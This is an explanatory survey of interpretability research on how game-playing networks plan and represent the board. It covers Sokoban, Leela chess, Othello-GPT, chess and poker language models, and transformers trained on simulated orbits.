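The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses points and makes no progress on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improves about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network more time to plan, though some of it may be accidental.

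### How a route grows and dies

Probes show what the plan contains but not how the network builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the network's weights to find out. A *channel* holds one number for each square of the board, and the three layers together have 96 channels in the part of the network's memory that matters most. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means that the player will later push a box from that square in one particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the player's own steps, and 29 mix several directions.

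Together these are the 59 *path channels*. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover the steps after that, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square, to be made at different times. When the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

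The network updates its channels with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values around it. The same weights apply to every square on the board. In the channels for pushes to the right, one kernel passes values to the next square on the right, which extends a route forward from a box. Another passes them to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Other kernels let a route turn by passing values between channels for different directions. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. If two directions are active on the same square, each lowers the other's value, and the route follows the stronger one.

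Walls produce negative values, which the kernels also spread. When a route runs into a wall, these values travel back along it from the blocked end and weaken it. Once the route is weak enough, it no longer suppresses competing routes, and one of them can grow.

The following grid is an invented example. The floor above it and to its left is open, so the player can get behind the box.

| | a | b | c | d |
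|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | floor | floor | wall |
| **2** | floor | wall | wall | wall |
| **3** | floor | floor | floor | target |

1. The input gives the box's square, a1, a value of 0.6 for "right" and 0.5 for "down". "Right" wins and suppresses "down".
2. The forward kernel extends "right" to b1 and c1. Meanwhile, the backward kernel starts from the target and marks "right" on c3, b3 and a3.
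3. The top route reaches the wall at d1, which has a value of −1.6. Suppose the backward kernel passes on half of any negative value. Then c1 receives −0.8, b1 receives −0.4 and a1 receives −0.2.
4. "Right" on a1 is now worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 for "down". "Down" wins and extends to a2.
5. A push down from a2 puts the box on a3, where the route from the target is waiting. The finished plan is down, down, right, right, right.

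The real network updates all squares at once and squashes the results, but Taufeeque and colleagues observed the same sequence in a 20×20 level, on a route growing backward from the target. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for places where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

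Their account also helped them fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the values fade before a long route is complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels as large as 25×25 squares, up from 15×15.

### The parts of a planner in Sokoban and in Leela

A planning program needs a way to represent states, a *transition model* that gives the result of each action, and an evaluation to choose between plans. Many also backtrack, giving up a line that fails and returning to an earlier choice. Researchers have located these parts to very different degrees in the two networks.

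| Part | Sokoban network | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| State | Channels for targets, boxes and the player, and a map of future pushes | Information about later moves on the squares involved, but no complete future position |
| Transition model | Kernels that follow a box from square to square, and negative values that rule out walls | Attention heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks |
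| Evaluation | Competition between routes, won by the stronger signal | Scores for moves and for the current position, but no located score for the end of a line |
| Backtracking | Negative values that travel back along a failed route | None located |

In some puzzles, Leela's late layers drop a move that the middle layers ranked higher. The dropped line wins in these puzzles, whereas backtracking would drop a line because it fails.

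Even in the Sokoban network, the transition model is incomplete. The kernels capture how a push moves a box, but a push is possible only if the player can reach the square behind the box. Bush and colleagues saw the network drop routes that broke this rule, but the kernels alone don't explain how it does this.

The most disputed part is whether the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues compare the procedure to a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that compares the predicted value of several plans. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this, because they could not find a separate value for each plan. In a later study, they found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them, but the choice depends little on how good each route is.

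In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two nearly finished routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route, although it loses points for every step. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. A short route is normally finished first, so the network usually picks it without comparing lengths. This is a planning procedure, since the network constructs possible routes, discards those that fail and acts on the one it selects, but it isn't a search in the stricter sense.

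### Would other networks plan this way?

The Sokoban network has about 1.29 million parameters, while the Leela network in the look-ahead study has roughly 85 times as many. The Sokoban network was also unusually easy to interpret, because its activations line up with the board and its kernels apply the same weights to every square.

Recurrence doesn't seem to be essential. Bush and colleagues also trained a network of 24 blocks that keeps nothing in memory between moves. Using probes, they found the same two concepts in it, and the arrows improved from block to block instead of from tick to tick. The box routes were clearest around block 10 and the player's path around block 16. Leela could in principle build a plan in the same gradual way. The evidence from this second network is preliminary, and the kernel analysis covers only the recurrent design. Four more training runs of the recurrent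 design produced similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also showed the competition between directions.

The difference between Sokoban and chess is a bigger obstacle to generalising. In Sokoban nothing moves unless the player moves it, and the targets are visible from the start, so a planner can safely build a route from both ends. A chess player has no fixed target square to work back from, and the opponent chooses every second move. A chess plan therefore has to work against the opponent's best reply as well as lead to a goal. Even if Leela does plan, there is little reason to expect it to use the Sokoban network's method.

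The account of the Sokoban network also has gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason. The network may push one box part of the way, move to a second, then return to the first, which saves steps. The researchers can explain how it finds a route for each box, but not what determines when it switches between boxes.

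## Does a model trained only on lists of moves represent the board?

The chess, Go, Hex and Sokoban networks all receive the board as input, so researchers can only study what further concepts the networks compute from it. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves. If its activations contain the board anyway, learning to predict moves has produced a *world model*, here meaning an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the true state behind the data.

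### What a list of moves leaves out

Othello starts with four discs in the middle of the board. White has d4 and e5, and Black has d5 and e4, with rows numbered from the top. Black moves first. A legal move puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player without a legal move must pass, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

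This is a possible opening:

| Move | Player | Discs that flip | Colour of d4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | Black | d4 | Black |
| c3 | White | d4 | White |
| c4 | Black | d4 | Black |
| e3 | White | d3 and e4 | Black |

The network receives only "d3, c3, c4, e3". The list doesn't include who made each move or the square d4, where the disc changed colour three times. After the fourth move, White has c3, d3, e3, e4 and e5, and Black has c4, d4 and d5. Someone who recorded each disc as it was placed but never flipped any would have the wrong colour for three of the eight discs, and the next legal moves depend on the colours.

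### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games has eight layers and 512 activations for each move. In games it had not seen, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a version trained on a much smaller set of human championship games, the rate was 5.17%.

Memorised games cannot explain the low error rate. Black has four possible first moves, and the team trained another copy of the network without the games that begin with one of them, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%. Some positions from the missing games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only lists of moves.

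The researchers then fitted probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer. A probe that identified every empty square correctly but assigned disc colours at random would misclassify about 24%, so the linear probes had found very little information about colour.

A non-linear probe, which adds one intermediate layer of computation, was wrong on 1.7% of squares at its best. For the championship version, the lowest error was 9.4%. A probe this flexible might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves in the activations. If so, it should also have succeeded on a copy of the network with random weights, but there it was wrong on about 26% of squares.

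### Editing one disc

In the opening above, Black moves next and has nine legal moves: b2, c2, d2, e2, f2, f3, f4, f5 and f6. If the disc on d5 were white instead of black, f3 and f5 would become illegal, and d6 and e6 would become legal. If a network uses its representation of the board, its predictions should change in the same way when researchers edit that one disc in its activations, even though the list of moves it was given stays the same.

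Li and colleagues made such edits through many small adjustments guided by the non-linear probe. They had to repeat the edit in five successive layers, because the next layer partly restored the original disc. To score the result, they counted the legal moves on the edited board and took that many of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move among those predictions counts as one error, and so does each legal move missing from them. In the example, a network that ignored the edit would make four errors.

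Across 1,000 test positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Across another 1,000 positions that could never arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The impossible positions are the more convincing test because the network could not have learned from any training game which moves follow them. It must therefore be applying something like the rules of the game to the edited board.

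The same edits show which discs affect the predicted probability of a given move. In the network trained on random games, that probability depended almost entirely on the discs that make the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, it also depended on many other discs, as one would expect from a network that learned to predict good moves.

### Mine, yours or empty

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels, not because Othello-GPT stores the board in a complicated form, as the failure had suggested. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. On the same network, linear probes for black, white and empty were at most 75% accurate, while linear probes for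 mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%.

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose the network stores a number m, which is +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and a number t, which is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc is then the product of the two:

| About to move | Disc is | m | t | m × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
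| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + c. To identify the colour, this sum would have to be positive in both rows where the disc is black and negative in both rows where it is white. But the sums in the two black rows add up to 2c, and so do the sums in the two white rows. Since 2c cannot be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works. A non-linear probe can compute the product, which is why it succeeded.

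The relative coding also suits the task. A legal move needs a line of "yours" discs that ends in a "mine" disc, whichever player is about to move. If the network labelled discs black and white instead, it would need one calculation for Black's turns and a mirror image for White's. In the example opening, the disc on d4 changes colour with each of the first three moves, but after each one it belongs to the opponent of the player who moves next. Its relative label therefore stays "yours" until White plays e3, which does not flip it.

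Correct labels also make editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the represented state of a square by adding the probe's direction for the new state in each layer, instead of making many small adjustments. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc from the represented board and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The later layers therefore respond to the same directions that the probes read.

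*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports the same contrast in an eight-layer network trained by a second team, with about 75% accuracy for absolute colours and up to 99.5% for relative ones. The team also trained smaller networks, the smallest of which, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the large one, where they were 91% accurate. But editing the internal representation of the board changed the predictions to match only in a four-layer network, not in one-layer networks.

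The board can therefore be decoded from both the one-layer and the four-layer networks, but only the four-layer network clearly uses it. Hazineh and colleagues also edited the eight-layer network one layer at a time. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, although the probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer. The researchers suggest that the network finishes computing the board in its middle layers and has already used it before the final ones.

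### A board on which no disc flips

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with a *floor*, the accuracy that a program can reach from a simple description of the input without any access to the network. For Othello, Garg used three descriptions, each including everything in the one before:

- The position of the square and the number of moves played give 62% accuracy.
- Information about the last four moves raises this to 66%.
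- Who placed a disc on the square, and how long ago, raises it to 80%.

The third description amounts to a board on which no disc ever flips, so any accuracy above 80% has to come from information about flips. The highest possible score is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg calls the gap between floor and ceiling the *headroom* and calculates how much of it a probe recovers:

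share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 80% | 74% | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

The linear probe for absolute colours does worse than a baseline that assumes pieces never flip, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence of a world model. With relative labels, a linear probe closes nearly all of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Garg concludes that the claim of a world model holds most strongly for relative labels. A second test supports this. When a linear probe that used the no-flip board was also given the network's activations, its accuracy rose from 81% to 99% for relative labels but did not improve for absolute ones.

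The 45% for the non-linear probe probably understates what the network represents. Garg fitted the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the results as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would close about 91% of the gap between the same baseline and perfect accuracy, though a baseline fitted on more data might also be higher. A disc's colour also follows from its relative label and whose turn it is, so a network that represents both has all the information about colour, even if a probe with little training data fails to learn how to combine them.

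A program that guessed at flips by a rule of thumb would set a higher baseline and shrink every share in the table. The result for the relative coding would still be hard to dismiss, because edits in that coding also change the predicted moves in the right way.

### Squares and colours as separate factors

Ordinary linear probes treat the board as 192 unrelated facts, since each of the 64 squares has three possible states and each combination has its own direction. A player sees more order than that, because "mine" means the same thing on every square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the 192 directions share parts in this way. Their probe learns a short list of numbers r for each square and another, f, for each state. It converts the network's activations into a table B and combines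 the three:

score for state c on square s = r(s) · B · f(c)

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes. To test whether the smaller size only reflected redundancy in the ordinary probes, the researchers compressed those to about the same size with a general-purpose method, and accuracy fell to 85%. Separating squares from states therefore captures real structure in the directions. Edits made through the new probe left almost no errors in the predicted moves, even when they changed several squares at once.

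The lists of numbers for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, although nothing in Othello-GPT's input indicates that, for example, c4 is next to d4. For a typical square, about 60% of the most similar squares are its actual neighbours, and most of the others lie on the same row, column or diagonal. The row and column distances between two squares explain 54% of the variation in their similarity, compared with 24% for a control probe trained on random codes for the same boards. The probe's design and the statistics of the game therefore account for some of the pattern but not all of it.

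Lee and colleagues chose in advance to treat squares and colours separately because this structure fits the game. They don't claim that the network itself computes this way, and another way of dividing up the directions might work equally well.

### Other language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the result depends on one type of network by training seven language models on Othello moves. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the much larger Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text gave no clear advantage and often made the models worse when they had few games to learn from. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of about 3% to 6%.

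The study fits a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measures how similar they are afterwards, rather than probing for the board. For random games, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 74% to 93%. The authors consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but it is weaker evidence that the models represent the board, because two models could have similar activations if both encode the latest move and the stage of the game. The compared models were also trained on only 20,000 games, and their predictions on random games were still illegal 24% to 38% of the time. The low error rates after full training show that many kinds of transformer can learn legal Othello, but it is still unclear whether they all represent the board the way Othello-GPT does.

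### Chess games as text

Random Othello games are artificial, and attempts to edit the board representation in the network trained on human games had worked poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human data set was too small. He trained a network on 16 million chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the larger of the two Othello championship collections. The network reads each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts one character at a time. The larger of its two versions has 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

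Karvonen's chess model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, rated at roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not copying. Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding a particular type and colour of piece, 13 states in all. They were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network with random weights. Following the Othello result, Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's and Black's turns.

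A floor like Garg's would also be useful here, and it might be high. Chess notation names the piece and the square it moves to, so a simple record of the last piece to reach each square would give much of the board. The editing experiment is therefore more informative than the probes. Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations, leaving the text unchanged. Without the deletion, only about 41% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, largely because it kept moving the missing piece. With the deletion, 92% were. The remaining errors may come from side effects, since deleting one pawn also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

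The games also depend on the players' skill, which the board doesn't show. A network that predicts human moves can do better if it estimates that skill. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. On a random network, it reached 69.3%, so a good part of the score doesn't depend on training.

To test whether the network uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the activations during play.

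| Start of the game | Win rate unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Subtracting skill could weaken the network just by disrupting it, although the network still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. Disruption would not explain why adding skill raised the win rate 2.6-fold in games that began with random moves. Karvonen suggests that the network treats random opening moves as a sign of weak players and so predicts weak moves. If so, it plays below its ability because its task is to continue the text plausibly, much as Maia plays weaker moves when its input contains a low rating.

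### Features found without labels

Most of the evidence so far that these models represent the board comes from probes trained to find that representation. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) instead trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Othello-GPT and a chess network, then checked whether the features matched properties of the board. Some matched with a precision above 95%. One chess feature is active when the player to move has a knight on f3. Another is active when a rook immediately threatens a queen, anywhere on the board. A third detects moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin.

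To compute *coverage*, the team finds the feature that best matches each property on a list and averages those features' F1 scores. If the best features for two properties have F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.5, coverage is 0.7. A second score measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from high-precision features alone.

Karvonen and colleagues designed these scores to compare ways of training autoencoders, and they assumed that the networks represent the board. A low score could therefore mean that the autoencoder missed a property that the network does represent. The individual features are still useful evidence, because the autoencoders learned them without board labels. Many other features reflect only superficial properties of the text, such as whether certain characters are present.

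### Poker and hidden cards

In Othello and chess, the moves determine the board exactly, but a poker player doesn't know the opponents' cards, so a network can only estimate its chances. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a version of GPT-2 on more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas Hold'em and probed it for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. Linear probes were about 80% accurate and non-linear ones about 98%. A probe also predicted the player's chance of winning with all other players' cards hidden. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations, which means they explained about a third of the variation in those estimates.

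This is much weaker evidence of a world model than the Othello results. The rank of a hand follows from a few cards that appear in the input, and both signals were strongest in the earliest layers, where activations are still close to the input. A non-linear probe might therefore compute much of the information itself instead of reading it from the network. The data also contained too few straights and flushes to test the rarer hands. Kamel and colleagues interpret the winning chances as a sign that the network tracks uncertainty, but a rough association between winning and high cards or pairs would produce a similar correlation. An edit like those in Othello could separate the two explanations. If changing the represented chance of winning made the network bet or fold accordingly, the network would be using an estimate of its chances, not just reacting to strong cards.

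## Is that board a model of the game or only enough to find legal moves?

Editing one disc in Othello-GPT's activations changes the moves it predicts, so the network uses a board. The edits don't show how the network works out the board from a list of moves, or whether the board is useful for anything beyond finding the next legal move. In 2024, a team tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT. Its best guess was that the network combines many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write a few lines of code that place each disc in turn and apply one flipping rule in all eight directions. The team could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

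### A rule for one column

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from this project, decodes one such rule. It belongs to a single neuron in layer 1, the second of the network's eight layers. A neuron here is one of the 2,048 intermediate activations in a layer's feed-forward step. The rule covers the top half of the e column:

If the latest move was e1, and e2 and e3 are occupied, push e2, e3 and e4 towards "yours".

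(The team labels these squares A4, B4, C4 and D4.) The rule is a guess that the move to e1 captured discs down the column. The disc on e1 belongs to the player who has just moved, so it is "yours" to the player about to move. Any discs captured down the column are now "yours" too. But a move to e1 can also capture along the top row or a diagonal, and then the discs below it may keep their colour. The rule doesn't need to check e4, which is filled from the start.

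The case study checked the rule on 50 games. In six of them, e2 or e3 was still empty when a player took e1, and the neuron stayed inactive. In another seven, at least one of the two squares held a "mine" disc, but the neuron became active anyway and shifted the model's internal board state in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the error, by layer 3 or 4 in six of the seven games.

A separate mechanism checks whether e2 is occupied. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry information about whether e2 appears earlier in the list of moves. If it doesn't, a neuron in layer 0 activates and suppresses the neuron in layer 1.

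Several neurons contribute even to this small update. In one position, the network's representation of e3 changed from undecided to "yours" between layers 0 and 1. The neuron supplied about 37% of that change, and roughly 60% of its activation came from the signal that e1 had just been played, so the rule "e1 was played" explains 20 to 25% of the change. Two similar neurons supplied another 30%. The rule also doesn't generalize to other parts of the board, so a different mechanism must update the d column.

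The team found rules for choosing moves too. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, such as two "yours" discs followed by a "mine" disc. For 75% of these patterns, some neuron in layers 4 to 6 detects a group of patterns for the same move almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is a useful shortcut because some moves, such as corners, can't be legal in the first few turns.

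Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They fitted each neuron with a decision tree, which is a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the squares and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons, but no compact rule of this kind fit the rest that closely.

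To test whether the network uses these rules, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make the same move legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column, and switched off the neurons for one of them. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 8% of positions with the other pattern. The rules therefore affect the predictions, but in most positions the network still found the move without those neurons, so it must have other ways to find it.

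### Could eight layers do better?

Commenters on the 2024 report argued that the network may have to use a long list of rules instead of an ordinary algorithm. An ordinary program updates the board up to 60 times, each time starting from the finished board of the move before. A transformer can't do this, because attention at each layer can take from earlier moves only what the layers below have already computed. The network finishes the boards after moves 20 and 21 at the same depth, so it can't use the finished board from move 20 to compute the one after move 21. It must build every board from partly finished information, in eight layers rather than 60 steps.

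Such information could take the form of guesses that are usually right. This would explain why the team saw the represented state of many squares swing back and forth in layers 0 to 4 and settle only around layer 5. Another commenter had tried to design the best possible method for this architecture and thought a collection of rules that promote and suppress each other might be close to it.

A third reply was that the rules may not be evidence against an algorithm. A fast circuit for adding two numbers consists of many simple logical operations carried out in parallel. Someone who examined them one at a time might see no algorithm, although a short recipe generates the whole circuit. If a short recipe also generated Othello-GPT's rules, they would amount to a compact algorithm written out in parallel. Close counterparts of the e-column rule in the other columns would be a first sign of this.

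Some evidence points to more general mechanisms. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that linear probes can also detect which discs the latest move flips, with an F1 score of up to 0.97. Singh and colleagues also cite another researcher's finding of circuits that pass changes in disc ownership from one move to later ones. Singh and colleagues' decision trees can't describe these circuits.

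### Learning new tasks from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a trained network learns something new, rather than studying its neurons. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the examples leave the question open. If a network has learned to represent an Othello game as a board, its answers to a new question about the game should depend on the board, not on the order of the moves.

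Their *inductive bias probe* turns this into a test:

1. Assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two move lists leading to the same board get the same label.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
3. Record its predictions for other move lists.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting each time from the original network.

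No single prediction is right or wrong, because the labels of new boards are arbitrary. What matters is which move lists the network treats alike. The researchers measure this in two ways:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

They then rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that always predicted 1 would treat equal boards alike but never distinguish different ones, while a network that gave each move list an arbitrary answer would distinguish different boards but fail to treat equal ones alike.

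In ordinary Othello data, two move lists that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could pass the test by recognising reordered lists. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues built the test from 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders, along with the shorter beginnings of those openings.

They tested trained and untrained versions of five kinds of network. The trained versions had already learned to predict Othello moves, while the untrained versions started the new tasks from random weights.

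| Network | Respecting state, untrained | Trained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet training on Othello made all five models worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer also got no better at treating identical boards alike, but the other four, which all carry a running memory from move to move, did.

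The second score is hard to interpret because the labels are random. A network that represented the board perfectly would still score lower if it tended to predict the same label for two boards that differ in one disc, even though that tendency is sensible for most real questions about Othello.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three natural questions about the board, such as whether Black or White has more discs, with more favourable results. The transformer that had already learned Othello answered that question with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. Prior training helped all five kinds of network on all three questions, so what they had learned about Othello was useful for more than finding legal moves.

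### Two boards with the same legal move

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. A strip of five squares is enough to show how different boards can share them. In this invented example, the usual rules apply and "mine" means the player about to move:

| | a | b | c | d | e | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | empty | empty | yours | mine | mine | b |
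| Board 2 | empty | empty | yours | mine | yours | b |

On both boards, the only legal move is b, which traps the disc on c against the one on d. A network that predicts only the next move can treat the boards as identical without losing accuracy. But the disc on e affects the score and the opponent's reply. The player about to move is ahead two discs to one on Board 1 and behind one to two on Board 2. After the move to b, the opponent has no legal move on Board 1, but can play a on Board 2 and trap three discs against the one on e.

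*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a *belief state* as a summary of the past that is enough to predict the whole future, not just the next item. A summary that merges the two boards is not a belief state. But a transformer can reread the full list of moves at every turn, so it can merge the boards now and still recover the disc on e when it matters.

To test whether networks merge different boards that have the same legal moves, Vafa and colleagues split the score for distinguishing boards by whether the legal moves matched. The trained transformer scored 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves. All five networks scored lower when the legal moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, many of the incorrect boards had exactly the right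 legal moves.

This is good evidence that legal moves influence how the networks generalise, but it may overstate the effect. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, and a network that grouped boards by overall similarity would produce a gap too.

The result also seems to conflict with the linear probes on Othello-GPT, which read almost every square correctly and would easily distinguish Board 1 from Board 2. The likely explanation is that Othello-GPT represents the board in its middle layers and converts it into legal moves in later ones, while a new task normally takes its input from the last layer. Legal moves may be much easier to use there than individual discs. If so, the network represents the board but does not start from that representation when it learns a new task.

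### Accurate orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test in physics. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of two bodies and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. The model predicted positions in new systems with an r² above 0.9999. The team then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

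In a larger experiment, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the predicted forces. Five samples of simulated systems produced five different laws. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

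Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model on one test set. If those predictions are just inaccurate, a formula search will find a different accidental fit for each sample.

The comparison was also uneven because the simple method was given each planet's mass and the transformer was not. The transformer could not infer the mass from positions, since a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a heavy sun. The researchers partly compensated by giving the transformer two true forces from each test system. Unknown masses can't explain the failure on our own solar system, where the researchers scaled the forces so that only their relative sizes mattered. The transformer's excellent predictions clearly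 had not made the force easy for it to work out.

### Number coding and a memory of two points

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to two design choices in the experiment. One is how the network received numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from data.

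The network had learned positions only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the original network's token representations, the probes recovered the coordinates with an r² of about 0.86. In the learned representation, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network can't compute the distances required to calculate the force.

On a simpler problem, predicting points on a wave, they measured how this error depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

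1 − r² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the data cuts it by a little more than half. Both figures come from a formula based on small networks, and extra data helped less at larger scales.

Vafa and colleagues had tried giving the network plain numbers instead of bins, but found that this worked worse. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up as the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and plain numbers then gave better predictions than bins.

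This still didn't produce Newton's law. With the last 100 positions as input, linear probes recovered the size and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an r² of about 0.998, but they recovered the force with an r² of only about 0.9. The network had apparently learned Kepler's solution, which is to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

The other design choice was therefore the length of this input, called the *context*. In Newtonian physics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one:

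next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms on the right continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term adds the effect of the force. A network with only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so it has to calculate this last term. When Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions, the result reversed, with r² rising to about 0.999 for the force and falling to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

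In this sense the network recovers Newton's law. However, the evidence comes from probes, which show that the force is decodable but not that the network uses it. The task was also easier than the original one, with one planet and a fixed sun of constant mass, so the force varied only with the planet's position.

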